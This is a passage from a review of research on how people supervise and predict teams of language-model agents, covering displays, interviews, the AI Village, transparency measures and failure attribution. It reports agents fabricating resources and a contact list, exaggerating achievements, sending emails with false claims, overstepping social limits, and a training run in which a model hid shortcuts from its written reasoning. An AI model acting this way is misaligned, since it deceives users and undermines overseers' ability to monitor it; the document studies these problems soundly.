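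Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that changes its display according to estimates of a person's trust and workload. In each mission, participants searched 15 simulated buildings, choosing light or heavy armour before entering each one. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury if gunmen were inside. Half the buildings contained gunmen. A robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70 per cent of the time.

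The robot had three displays. The first gave only its finding and recommendation, the second added a bar showing how much danger it had sensed, and the third also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Arithmetic shows why the images could matter. If the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. Following its advice takes, on average,

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9 \text{ seconds}$$

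Heavy armour always takes 7 seconds, while always following the robot averages 8 seconds per building across both kinds of recommendation. Without further evidence, a participant would therefore do better to wear heavy armour even when the robot recommends light. Someone who can tell from the images whether there are gunmen averages 5 seconds. High trust in this robot was a mistake unless the participant could check its advice.

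To build the system, the researchers collected data from 196 people who used each display for a whole mission. They treated trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low, and estimated them from what people did. Agreeing with the robot was taken as a sign of high trust, and responding slowly as a sign of high workload. The model gave the probability that each display would move a person from one state to another, depending on the robot's current recommendation and whether its previous recommendation had been right.

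The system then chose displays to maximise a weighted reward:

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1 - \zeta) R_W$$

The weight $\zeta$ sets how much good decisions, rewarded by $R_T$, matter compared with quick ones, rewarded by $R_W$. When both mattered equally ($\zeta = 0.5$), the system never showed the images, because studying them took too long. At $\zeta = 0.91$ or $0.95$, it showed the images if the person was very likely to have high trust, and so most likely to accept a wrong recommendation without checking.

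The researchers tested the system on two new groups of 100 and 97 people. Among the fixed displays, the one with images led to the best decisions but slower responses. The adaptive versions fell between the fullest and simplest displays on both measures. With $\zeta = 0.91$, people made better decisions than with the fixed middle display, but took longer. Adaptation therefore let the designers adjust the trade-off between accuracy and speed, but did not eliminate it.

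The delay is substantial for this task. The model's average response time is about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload. This 2.3-second difference exceeds the 2 seconds per building that perfect information could save someone who would otherwise always wear heavy armour. In a real search, avoiding an injury would matter far more than saving 20 seconds.

The estimate of trust also measures little more than agreement. In the model, a person in a state of high trust agrees with the robot 98 per cent of the time, and one in a state of low trust disagrees more than 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor who agrees with the cost agent after carefully checking its reasons would therefore look the same as one who agrees out of habit, except perhaps for taking longer.

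An adaptive display can itself be hard to predict. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to people who kept the same display for a whole mission. The finished system sometimes changed displays between buildings, and the model doesn't account for the effect of these changes. At the refund desk, a supervisor who sees no warning beside a decision could conclude that the agent was certain, when the system had hidden the warning because the supervisor seemed busy.

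## Field studies and interviews about agent teams at work

People who work with agents often have to find out for themselves what the agents did, and some build their own displays, whereas in experiments on displays the researchers decide what people see. The evidence on how people manage at work comes from interviews, activity logs and companies' descriptions of their own products. Nearly all of it concerns language-model agents, so it is closer to the refund desk than experiments with gauges and drones are.

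### When engineers can't see why runs differ

In the research feature of Anthropic's Claude, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents that each look into part of the question. According to Anthropic's 2025 engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, runs differed even when the prompts were identical. One agent might search three sources and another ten, and both could reach a sound answer. The engineers usually couldn't say in advance which steps were correct, so they judged the result and whether the process was reasonable.

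Small changes to the lead agent could also change the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers didn't foresee. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The engineers responded with fuller instructions and rules for matching effort to the question, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four subagents for a comparison. Someone who knows these rules can at least predict roughly how many agents a question will involve.

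Users reported that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a poor search query, a bad source or a failed tool. Adding traces to the live system let the engineers find the causes. They also monitor how agents make decisions and interact, without reading individual conversations. Both practices help engineers explain a failure afterwards, which is easier than telling a user in advance what the agents will do.

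Updates are another source of variation. Agents may be in the middle of a task when engineers release a change, so old and new versions run side by side while traffic gradually moves to the new one. Two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may therefore use different versions of the system without knowing it.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for customers, is more cautious about using several agents. It warns that each additional agent is another source of unexpected behaviour, and that teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate agents lost context at every handoff. Some teams spent months on such systems before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well.

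The guide still recommends separate agents when a single agent would have to switch between conflicting roles, such as patient customer support and critical code review, because specialised agents behave more consistently. That could make them easier to predict for anyone who can see which agent is acting. The benefit depends on the orchestrator sending each request to the right agent.

Anthropic sells the models it describes and has little reason to invent mistakes, so the mistakes it admits are more convincing than the successes it claims. Neither account gives how often runs differed or how many failures the traces explained.

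### What builders mean by transparency

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. All had built a multi-agent tool from language models, either a proof of concept or a working system, and used it in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had non-technical jobs, such as design or product management. The researchers asked only one question directly about transparency, but participants also brought it up when they discussed their motives, their routines and their tools' limitations.

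Participants meant different things by transparency. One wanted to know at every moment what an agent knew, because corrupted information could lead to a bad decision. Another wanted published code and models so that outsiders could reproduce the results. A third complained that users never learn the limits of a tool's abilities, and a fourth pointed out that companies list what a product can do but rarely what it can't.

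Naik and colleagues sort these views by who needs the information:

| Audience | What participants thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Developers | Logs of agents' messages and decisions, each agent's current information, code that others can run again |
| Users | A short account of the system's purpose and limits, evidence that it works, a readable view of how the agents cooperate |
| Auditors and regulators | The data behind an answer, the steps that led to it, known biases, licences and rules for keeping data |

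These needs can conflict. A log detailed enough for a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor has to check. One participant said that agents talk so much that it is hard to keep track of what is going on. A readable view can also take several forms. One builder would show agents that converse as a group chat and agents that follow a business process as a diagram. Another objected that an interface needn't be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

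Much of what participants wanted would explain a decision after it was made. An audit log can show the refund desk's supervisor why the cost agent refused yesterday's request, but it helps the supervisor predict the response to tomorrow's request only if they can infer a general rule from it. A statement of what information each agent has and what it can't do would help more directly with prediction.

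The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant, who considered transparency essential for trust and for making a system part of a business. But this participant said that potential adopters first want proof that the system works, and demand transparency only once they rely on it. Another participant said that developers, similarly, usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

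Waiting to add traces is risky. If the shop installs its agents without them and asks six months later why the agents disagree, it may be unable to explain the early decisions because the system never recorded them. The staff will also have formed expectations by then, some of them wrong. Anthropic's engineers seem to have started without tracing too, since they describe it as a response to failures they couldn't diagnose.

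The interviews can't show how common this pattern is. The builders interviewed also described what auditors and ordinary users need, but the researchers didn't interview those groups separately. A customer-service supervisor might want something that none of the builders mentioned.

### People who supervise several agents

Even experienced software developers find a single agent hard to anticipate. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. One developer said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. Another said an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the same project. A third didn't know which model the agent used, because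 another team had set it up.

The developers controlled the agent mostly before and after it worked. They wrote files of standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take and divided projects into small tasks. Small tasks made the agent easier to predict because they left it fewer decisions. Few developers watched an agent as it worked, although some treated an unusually long run as a warning sign. If an agent went wrong, some found it better to stop it and start again than to correct it.

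Developers reviewing finished work often treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This is risky. One developer estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about a tenth of the time and sounded just as confident when wrong. Models have improved since these interviews, but developers still have to check whether a plan matches the work.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who run several agents at once, most of whom used two to four. On average, these developers did 45 per cent of their coding with several agents and 49 per cent with one. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to it, and others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

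Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that no agent would touch another's output. They kept the group manageable mainly by keeping the agents from interacting, which hardly makes it a multi-agent system. One developer found that when agents did overlap, reconciling their work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. The refund desk can't separate its agents so completely, because they share customers and a policy.

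In a second study, Long and colleagues surveyed 16 developers before testing a tool with them:

| Difficulty with several agents | Developers reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Working out why agents made their decisions | 15 |
| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 |
| Mental effort of switching between agents | 14 |
| Keeping track of agents | 11 |
| Missing a change in an agent's status | 11 |
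| Knowing when to step in | 10 |
| Dividing up the work | 8 |

These numbers come from 16 people at one company, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running several agents. The survey also covered the problems that the tool was meant to solve. It is better evidence that the problems exist than of how widespread they are.

The tool helped developers divide tasks between agents, kept a log, and showed which agents were working, finished or waiting for an answer. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on a project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on a similar one without it. They completed an average of 5.7 of six tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it, and ran about one more agent at peak when using it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

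The tool improved what Johnson and colleagues call observability but, as far as the developers could tell, not directability. It showed them when an agent needed attention, but they still had to understand the code to know what to tell the agent. The test also left out reviewing and merging code, which might have taken longer because of the extra output. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial of three research agents running at once, in which users struggled to manage the overwhelming amount of information.

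*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) covers a much longer period, 306 days of a single physician and researcher's work with a main agent and a set of specialised roles. Of 2,444 dated sections in the system's notes, 1,340 contained at least one word such as "failed", "bug", "corrected" or "verification". These sections averaged 9.3 per active day up to late May and 2.5 after that.

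The drop could mean that the agents became more reliable, that Alzahrani and the agents wrote less down, or that the work changed. Notes that mentioned completed work also became less frequent, falling from 5.0 to 3.4 per active day. A keyword count can't distinguish between these explanations, and a "verification" it counted may have found nothing wrong. The count also doesn't show how well Alzahrani could predict what the agents would do. Alzahrani built, used and evaluated the system alone.

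### One agent with many partners

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which several people share one agent, unlike the refund desk, where one person supervises several agents. Google's Team Agent could read a team's chat and documents, file software bugs, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. More than 20 teams at one company used it over five months, each with its own copy and its own memory. Because each team had only one agent, the study can't show how people cope with a group of different agents.

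The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven of the participants were software engineers, and their experience with the agent ranged from one week to five months. The paper's authors include the agent's developers, but separate researchers conducted the interviews, and the developers saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings.

Team Agent broke unwritten rules. It treated old drafts as current policy and covered documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between versions. One team's developers lost part of a morning to these comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked a colleague how a poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version. The file was in a shared folder, but its maker didn't want anyone to see it yet. The agent took jokes literally and offered to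 schedule meetings for people who were happily debating in the chat.

A human colleague with the same access would probably have known not to make these mistakes, so people had little reason to expect them. One participant said that agents do some things very well and others very badly, a combination they rarely saw in people. They therefore could not predict much about how the agent would behave in a conversation from its skill at debugging.

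Sharing the agent also made it harder to know who had influenced it. One participant, who compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people, asked it to respond less. It agreed, but the participant couldn't see where its memory had changed. If the request did change its behaviour, the other team members might not have known why the agent had become quieter.

The agent could make people harder to predict. When it reacted to a request for help in the group chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, so the person who had asked got no help. Emoji reactions caused similar confusion because team members used them to signal that they had seen or handled something.

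Many participants thought the agent should earn its freedom to act. Some teams gave it low-risk tasks first, as they would a new employee, and others resented that it had started with so much initiative. One participant said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another learned not to trust it and began ignoring it early on. Starting with small tasks also lets people learn an agent's habits while surprises do little harm, though it may not show much about how the agent will handle harder work.

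People also lost some control over their own conversations. The agent sometimes sent private messages criticising someone's tone, and several participants felt watched. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. The agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list, but one participant complained that nobody had agreed to receive them. A setting like the approved list doesn't make an agent more predictable to people who don't know about it.

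Other participants liked the same behaviour. One was impressed when the agent privately objected to public criticism from an engineering lead, and another could imagine it correcting a manager whom no colleague dared to correct. The agent also found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. Its initiative led to some of its most useful actions as well as its most disruptive ones, so a strict limit would prevent some of the useful ones too.

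Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, so the number on each side doesn't show how common each view was in the company. They relied on what people remembered and didn't measure changes in behaviour, so they couldn't confirm one participant's impression that the team used its chat less after the agent arrived.

### Different models in one village

In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents built on models from several companies pursue goals together. Each has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the operators gave 19 models 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. Viewers can read the agents' messages, memories and reasoning, and use them to check many of the operators' statements.

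In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that each company's agents had recognisable habits. OpenAI's agents often abandoned the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, Google's tended to assume that a system was broken, and Anthropic's exaggerated their achievements. A viewer who knew these habits could have made some useful predictions about the agents' behaviour.

The logs aren't enough to tell whether the models caused these habits, because the Village had only one copy of each model. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro saved a series of interface errors to its memory and then attributed its own misclicks to more interface errors. Tekofsky acknowledges that a fresh copy might not have done the same. Repeated runs with copies of one model, as in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, would help separate the effects of the model from the effects of its memories.

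Agents' behavior also changed when companies released new models. OpenAI's o3 regularly neglected its goals and made up resources such as a phone or a budget, but GPT-5.2 had done neither by the end of the year. Someone who had learned to expect these problems from OpenAI's agents would have been wrong about the newest one.

GPT-4.1 was one of the chattiest models in the Village. AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* attributes such differences mostly to the speed of the connection to each model and to the software around it. Even an accurate count of how much an agent talks can therefore mislead viewers about its traits.

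In the Village's best-known mistake, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist while the agents were organising an event. The other agents believed the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", but the agents may also have accepted the claim because they had no particular reason to doubt a teammate. The distinction affects what a supervisor should expect, since an agent that agrees to please others may repeat a false claim even when it has evidence against it.

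Agents could also confuse themselves with one another. *The best lack all conviction*, an account of one day in the Village, reports that at 10:29 Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a question a reader had left on its blog. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had mentioned the question earlier and would answer it on its own blog. At 10:54, it reported a "false completion" after failing to find the comment. The times and messages in the account show the mix-up but not its cause. A person who relied on Sonnet's message would have looked for the comment in the wrong place.

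The operators reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Other false statements came without warning. When o3 couldn't find real data, it often used plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. A supervisor who watched only for stated intentions to deceive would have missed these errors. The summaries may also leave out part of an agent's reasoning.

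The agents' memories are summaries as well. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer after it had grown to 27 agents. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save, and condenses its memory file when the file gets too long. It may keep a conclusion but leave out the doubts attached to it. The agent then acts with more confidence than its earlier work justified, and a person who reads its memory can't see why.

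Kozobarich also found that agents wrote guides and lists of lessons, then didn't consult them and learned the same lessons again. Calling this something like "archival panic" is an interpretation, but the repeated work is visible in the record. At the refund desk, the supervisor couldn't assume that adding a rule to a shared guide would change any decision unless the system made the agents read it.

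The Village offers little direct evidence about human collaborators, because the operators closed the chat to the public partway through 2025. But the agents often surprised the operators, who discovered only afterwards that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims, and that some recipients regarded the agents' thank-you messages as spam. The operators had access to detailed logs but did not foresee either problem.

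Reading agents' conversations may also be a poor way to learn how they differ. *OpenLife* (2026) followed a group of agents on the chat platform Discord. In early April, the agents were almost impossible to tell apart by what they produced on their own initiative. By mid-May this had become much easier, and the differences remained through June. In conversation, however, the agents stayed nearly indistinguishable throughout. The developers changed the system during this period, so the study can't establish why the agents diverged.

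## Transparency measures proposed for teams of language-model agents

Agents that sound alike in conversation can still act differently, so a supervisor needs other ways to predict what a team will do. Designers have proposed naming the agents, describing what each can do, showing plans in advance and recording everything for later review. Each measure addresses only some of the reasons agents are hard to predict.

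### Why agents seem inconsistent

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems that arise when people work with language-model agents, including inconsistency.

The simplest source of unpredictability is randomness. If a user asks an agent for the same chart several times, it may choose a different drawing tool or style each time. It may even fetch the data from an online service one time and make it up from memory another time.

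Orchestration also depends on circumstances. Even if a model always gave the same output for the same input, the rules for choosing the next action or passing work to another agent would respond to an environment that the agents keep changing. At the refund desk, the retention agent gets the headphone request only if that agent is free.

Finally, the user may lack information that the agent has. A shopping agent might buy an expensive part because the cheaper one won't fit, and the purchase will look like a mistake to a user who doesn't know this.

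A supervisor who sees opposite replies to two identical stories can't tell which cause is at work, and different measures help with different causes.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent names | Which agent is acting | Differences between agents | The person has to learn each agent's habits |
| Capability descriptions | Each agent's tools, data, rules and limits | Differences in instructions and information | Someone has to keep them up to date |
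| Plans before action | What an agent is about to do | Any cause, but for one decision | Delay and repeated approvals |
| Views of messages | What agents tell one another | Influence between agents | A lot of reading |
| Traces | What happened, in order | Any cause that the system recorded, afterwards | Time and expertise |
| Summaries | The main events | Whatever the summary keeps | Lost detail |

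Bansal and colleagues based these remedies on earlier research and their own experience of building agents, and didn't test them on users. Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues developed the principles of HAX (Human-AI-Experience), a design framework from Cisco's Outshift unit, with help from more than 40 experts, but left formal user studies to future work (*Designing The Internet of Agents*, 2025). The closest tests with people are therefore the experiments with drones, gauges and games, and the small trial in which 16 developers used a tool that showed the status of their coding agents.

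### Names and capability descriptions

At the two-agent desk, seeing the agents' names raised a supervisor's share of correct guesses from 50 to 90 per cent, but only if the supervisor already knew how often each agent refunds. A capability description could give a new supervisor some of that knowledge. Bansal and colleagues discuss an "agent card", modelled on the model cards that companies publish to describe what a trained model is for and how well it performs. Model cards can be too long for casual users; GPT-4's is over 60 pages long.

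A short card can also mislead by leaving out the conditions under which an agent has a capability. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot a well-known dataset about leaves. It plotted simulated data instead, because the part of the system that ran code had no internet access, although ChatGPT could browse the web in other situations. A card that listed web browsing as a capability would have been accurate but would have led the user to expect the real data. A card that covered every such condition might be impractically long.

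At the refund desk, the most useful fact about the cost agent is that it counts the thirty days from the customer's message. Its instructions might not include this, because the policy doesn't specify a starting date and the agent chooses one itself. The shop could find out by testing the agent on invented requests, then put the result on the card, for example "refused 18 of 20 requests in which the fault appeared within thirty days but the customer's message came later". The supervisor could also use such a figure to see how much the agent's decisions vary by chance, which a list of tools and instructions can't show. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model, instructions or memory changed.

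Orchestrators may also read such descriptions when assigning tasks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their own private information, and its categories include "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability". Rewording the retention agent's card could thus change which requests it receives, even if the agent stayed the same. A supervisor would see more refusals and might wrongly conclude that an agent had become stricter.

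### Plans before action

When an agent shows its plan, the supervisor can read what it is about to do instead of having to predict it. The plan already reflects any effects of routing, randomness and hidden information, because the orchestrator has chosen an agent and the agent has chosen an answer. But each plan covers only one decision, and approving hundreds of them may teach the supervisor little about what the next plan will be.

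Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents ask permission for steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps carry out the rest without asking. In one of their examples, a storage agent deletes old files without consulting the user, including important project documents. In another, a social media agent reports every small change, and the user misses the one important notice, about a post the agent had rescheduled to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

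If the refund desk gets 300 requests a day and reading a plan takes 20 seconds, approving every plan would take 100 minutes. If one request in ten is borderline, approving only those plans would take ten minutes, but the agents would first have to identify them. The cost agent may not classify counting from the date of the message as doubtful. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate what users expect and give more detail when a step is likely to surprise them, which would require a good model of the supervisor.

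Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it, and that an action may already be under way by the time the person answers. They add that people may want to give different permissions for different parts of a job, such as letting an agent gather information but keeping control of the final decision.

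HAX matches what the user sees to the stage of the work. Before the agents start, the screen should show their goals, planned actions and assumptions, and let the user change them. While the agents weigh options, it should show their reasoning, the trade-offs and their confidence. If they disagree or something goes wrong, it should show the disagreement or error and a way to correct it. During execution, it should show progress and a log, and let the user undo steps. The assumptions may be most useful to the refund desk's supervisor, who can correct one such as "thirty days counted from the message" once and look out for it afterwards.

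A user who approves each agent's plan separately can miss conflicts between the plans. Scibelli and colleagues describe a travel system in which one agent books a hotel, a second cancels it and books a cheaper one, and a third schedules meetings around the first booking. A user could find nothing wrong with any single plan, and would notice the problem only if the screen showed how the plans depended on one another.

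A sensible plan can also go out of date. An agent buying office supplies might find that some items are out of stock, or that the cheapest shop won't deliver until next month. Bansal and colleagues therefore treat showing what an agent is doing now and showing what it is about to do as separate problems.

### Views of messages between agents

A plan may not show that another agent's message influenced it. The builders Naik and colleagues interviewed suggested showing messages as a group chat or a diagram, depending on how the agents work together.

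Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for companies that build such systems, describes several ways to arrange agents, which would need different views. In one, an orchestrator hands out tasks and collects the results, and a tree diagram can show which agent got which task. But one agent's findings reach another only if the orchestrator passes them on, and the guide warns that critical details are often lost after several handoffs. A line on the diagram would show that a message was sent, but not what the orchestrator had left out.

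On a message bus, agents publish events and a router delivers each event to the agents that handle its type. One security alert might set off a chain of events across five agents, and reconstructing that chain takes careful logging. If the router drops an event, the system keeps running but no agent handles the alert. A list of unanswered requests might reveal this failure, but a group chat would not, because there would be no message to show.

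Agents can also coordinate through a shared database, without a leader. They may then do the same work twice, or keep reacting to each other's entries without making progress. Anthropic considers the results less predictable because they emerge from the agents' interactions and not from a design. Since these agents send few direct messages, a supervisor would learn more from a history of changes to the database than from a chat window.

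In a fourth arrangement, agents take assignments from a queue and keep working for a long time, which lets each build up knowledge of its own area. This improves their work, but agents that started as identical copies may then need separate names and cards.

Anthropic advises most builders to start with an orchestrator because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. This arrangement is probably also the easiest for a supervisor to follow, although Anthropic's guide includes no measurements or user tests.

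### A trace of the headphone request

Suppose the cost agent refuses the request about the headphones. A shortened trace might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Message arrives on day 32 and reports a fault on day 29 | What did the customer ask? |
| 09:14:03 | Orchestrator assigns the request to the cost agent, the only one free | Which agent acted, and why that one? |
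| 09:14:04 | Cost agent receives the message, the policy and its instruction to keep refunds low, but no purchase history | What did the agent know, and what was its objective? |
| 09:14:06 | Cost agent reads the fraud agent's note about a false headphone claim | Did another agent influence it? |
| 09:14:09 | Cost agent gives its reason: the message came after day 30 | How does the agent explain its decision? |
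| 09:14:10 | System sends a refusal signed "Customer Care" | What did the customer receive? |

Someone who reads this can tell the customer what happened. The entry about the assignment also shows why the next similar request may get a different answer.

The trace doesn't show whether the date or the fraud agent's note led to the refusal, because the cost agent saw both. HAX recommends a plain-language log that shows how each step led to the next, but a list of events in order can't by itself show which one caused the refusal. An engineer could rerun the request from 09:14:06 repeatedly, with and without the note, since the agent might change its answer by chance in a single rerun. If the agent refuses nine times in ten with the note and four times in ten without it, the note made a large difference.

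The trace is also limited to what the shop can access. If the fraud agent belonged to an outside company, the trace might contain the agent's note but not the earlier cases the note was based on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* identifies several kinds of failure that arise only when agents have private information, separate owners or separate working environments.

### Whether a full record is enough

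If a complete record made a system understandable, a careful reader could use it to find out what went wrong. Researchers test this by giving a language model the record of a failed task and asking which agent was responsible for the failure and at which step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and later steps adjusted accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

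$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

Even experts found this difficult. Three of them spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. To check one step, they might have to open the websites an agent had visited and work out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

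The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time. It was better at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but still succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. In logs of at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step less often than random guessing would have when it read everything at once. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all methods was close to zero.

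Some of the difficulty came from missing information, because the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably explain at least 21 per cent of these failures from the agents' outputs alone. They collected another 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the design of the system. They also made the runs repeatable, so that a method could test what would have happened if a suspicious step had gone differently.

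*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves how a model reads a log. It links each step to the later steps that used its results, marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces the effects of each. A model then compares the suspected steps and chooses one. In one case, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the system answered "five" when the correct number was six. The wrong number appeared at step 19, but DeFA traced it to the comparison at step 16.

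| Failures and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, best result on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, GLM-5.2, best result on each measure with the same methods | 62.5% | 31.5% |
| Who&When, GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

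The GPT-4o averages give equal weight to automatically generated and hand-built systems, so they aren't exactly comparable with the two rows below them. Still, with the same simple methods, GLM-5.2, a much newer model, found the right step roughly twice as often as GPT-4o. Tracing how information moved between steps raised GLM-5.2's success rate from 31.5 to 52.7 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a full record helped considerably, but the method that used it still missed the right step in about seven cases out of ten.

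A full record therefore makes an explanation possible, but finding it can still be hard. A company that wants useful traces should record what each agent read, because removing the inputs from Chen and colleagues' records lowered the success rate for steps from 30 to 19 per cent. DeFA's findings suggest also recording which earlier results each step used.

DeFA did much better on 300 failures from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, identifying the right agent 85 per cent of the time and the right step 80 per cent of the time. But researchers created those failures by deliberately inserting errors, and a single reading of the log was enough to identify the right step 70 per cent of the time. Failures in ordinary work may be harder to trace, as the original Who&When results suggest.

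Even DeFA identifies the wrong agent in 28 per cent of the original Who&When failures, so a supervisor who adjusts their trust in each agent by these results would sometimes lose trust in one that had done nothing wrong. Totals across failures may be a safer guide to which agent to watch. In one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

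There isn't always one right answer about which agent was responsible for a failure. Suppose the cost agent misreads a date, and a checking agent misses the error and approves the refusal. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cost agent made the decisive mistake because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. When their experts first labelled the failures separately, they agreed fairly well but not completely (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' answers and their reasons when a failure is ambiguous.

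These tests measure how well software finds the cause of a failure. A person with a good display might do better or worse. The tests also involve explaining a failure after it happens, not predicting what the agents will do.

### When agents leave things out of their reasoning

A trace often includes an agent's own short, plain-language account of why it acted. Mirsky and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. At the refund desk, for example, the cost agent might cite the date as its reason even though the fraud agent's note changed its decision.

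Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved a great deal. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

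This result comes from one training run with one model, and a shortcut in training is different from a refund decision. The same mechanism could still affect a shop that trains its agents. If managers penalise the cost agent for writing "refuse, to keep refunds low" in its traces, the agent may learn to cite the return policy while refusing the same requests for the same reason. The explanation would then look more respectable, but the supervisor would be less able to use it to predict the agent's next decision.

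Comparing an agent's stated reasons with its actions is a partial safeguard. If the cost agent says it refused a request because the message was late, it should approve an otherwise identical request that arrived on day 29. If it refuses that request too, the stated reason was incomplete, even if nobody knows the real one. These checks take extra runs and work best for decisions the shop can safely repeat with invented customers.

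### Summaries and a single visible agent

Few supervisors have half an hour to study each failure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents give an overview of what they did and let the user open the details and original sources. They also want agents to report side effects, especially irreversible ones. For example, an agent booking a flight might sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price. If it reported only that the flight was booked, the user would not know about the card.

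HAX proposes a program that would filter, order and adapt all the agents' output to suit the user's situation before it reaches the screen. This could spare the supervisor from following three streams of messages. But it would also add another agent whose choices the supervisor has to anticipate, and nobody has yet tested whether the program helps people understand a team better.

Summaries can hide the disagreements between agents that make a team unpredictable. If two agents recommend refunding a pair of headphones and one flags possible fraud, the orchestrator may report only that the team approved the refund. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a majority vote, or a language model acting as judge, can produce an answer without showing why the opposing claims were rejected, and that a single recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed. A better summary would be "approved, two to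 one; the fraud agent recommended getting the headphones back first", with a link to the relevant entries in the trace.

DeFA combines detail and overview by dividing a long log into segments and reading the one it is examining in full, alongside short summaries of all the others. Removing this segmentation made DeFA less accurate. A display for people could similarly show the questionable decision in full, with one line for everything before and after it. The method's benefit to a language model is only weak evidence that it would help a person, though both have trouble finding one important detail in a long document.

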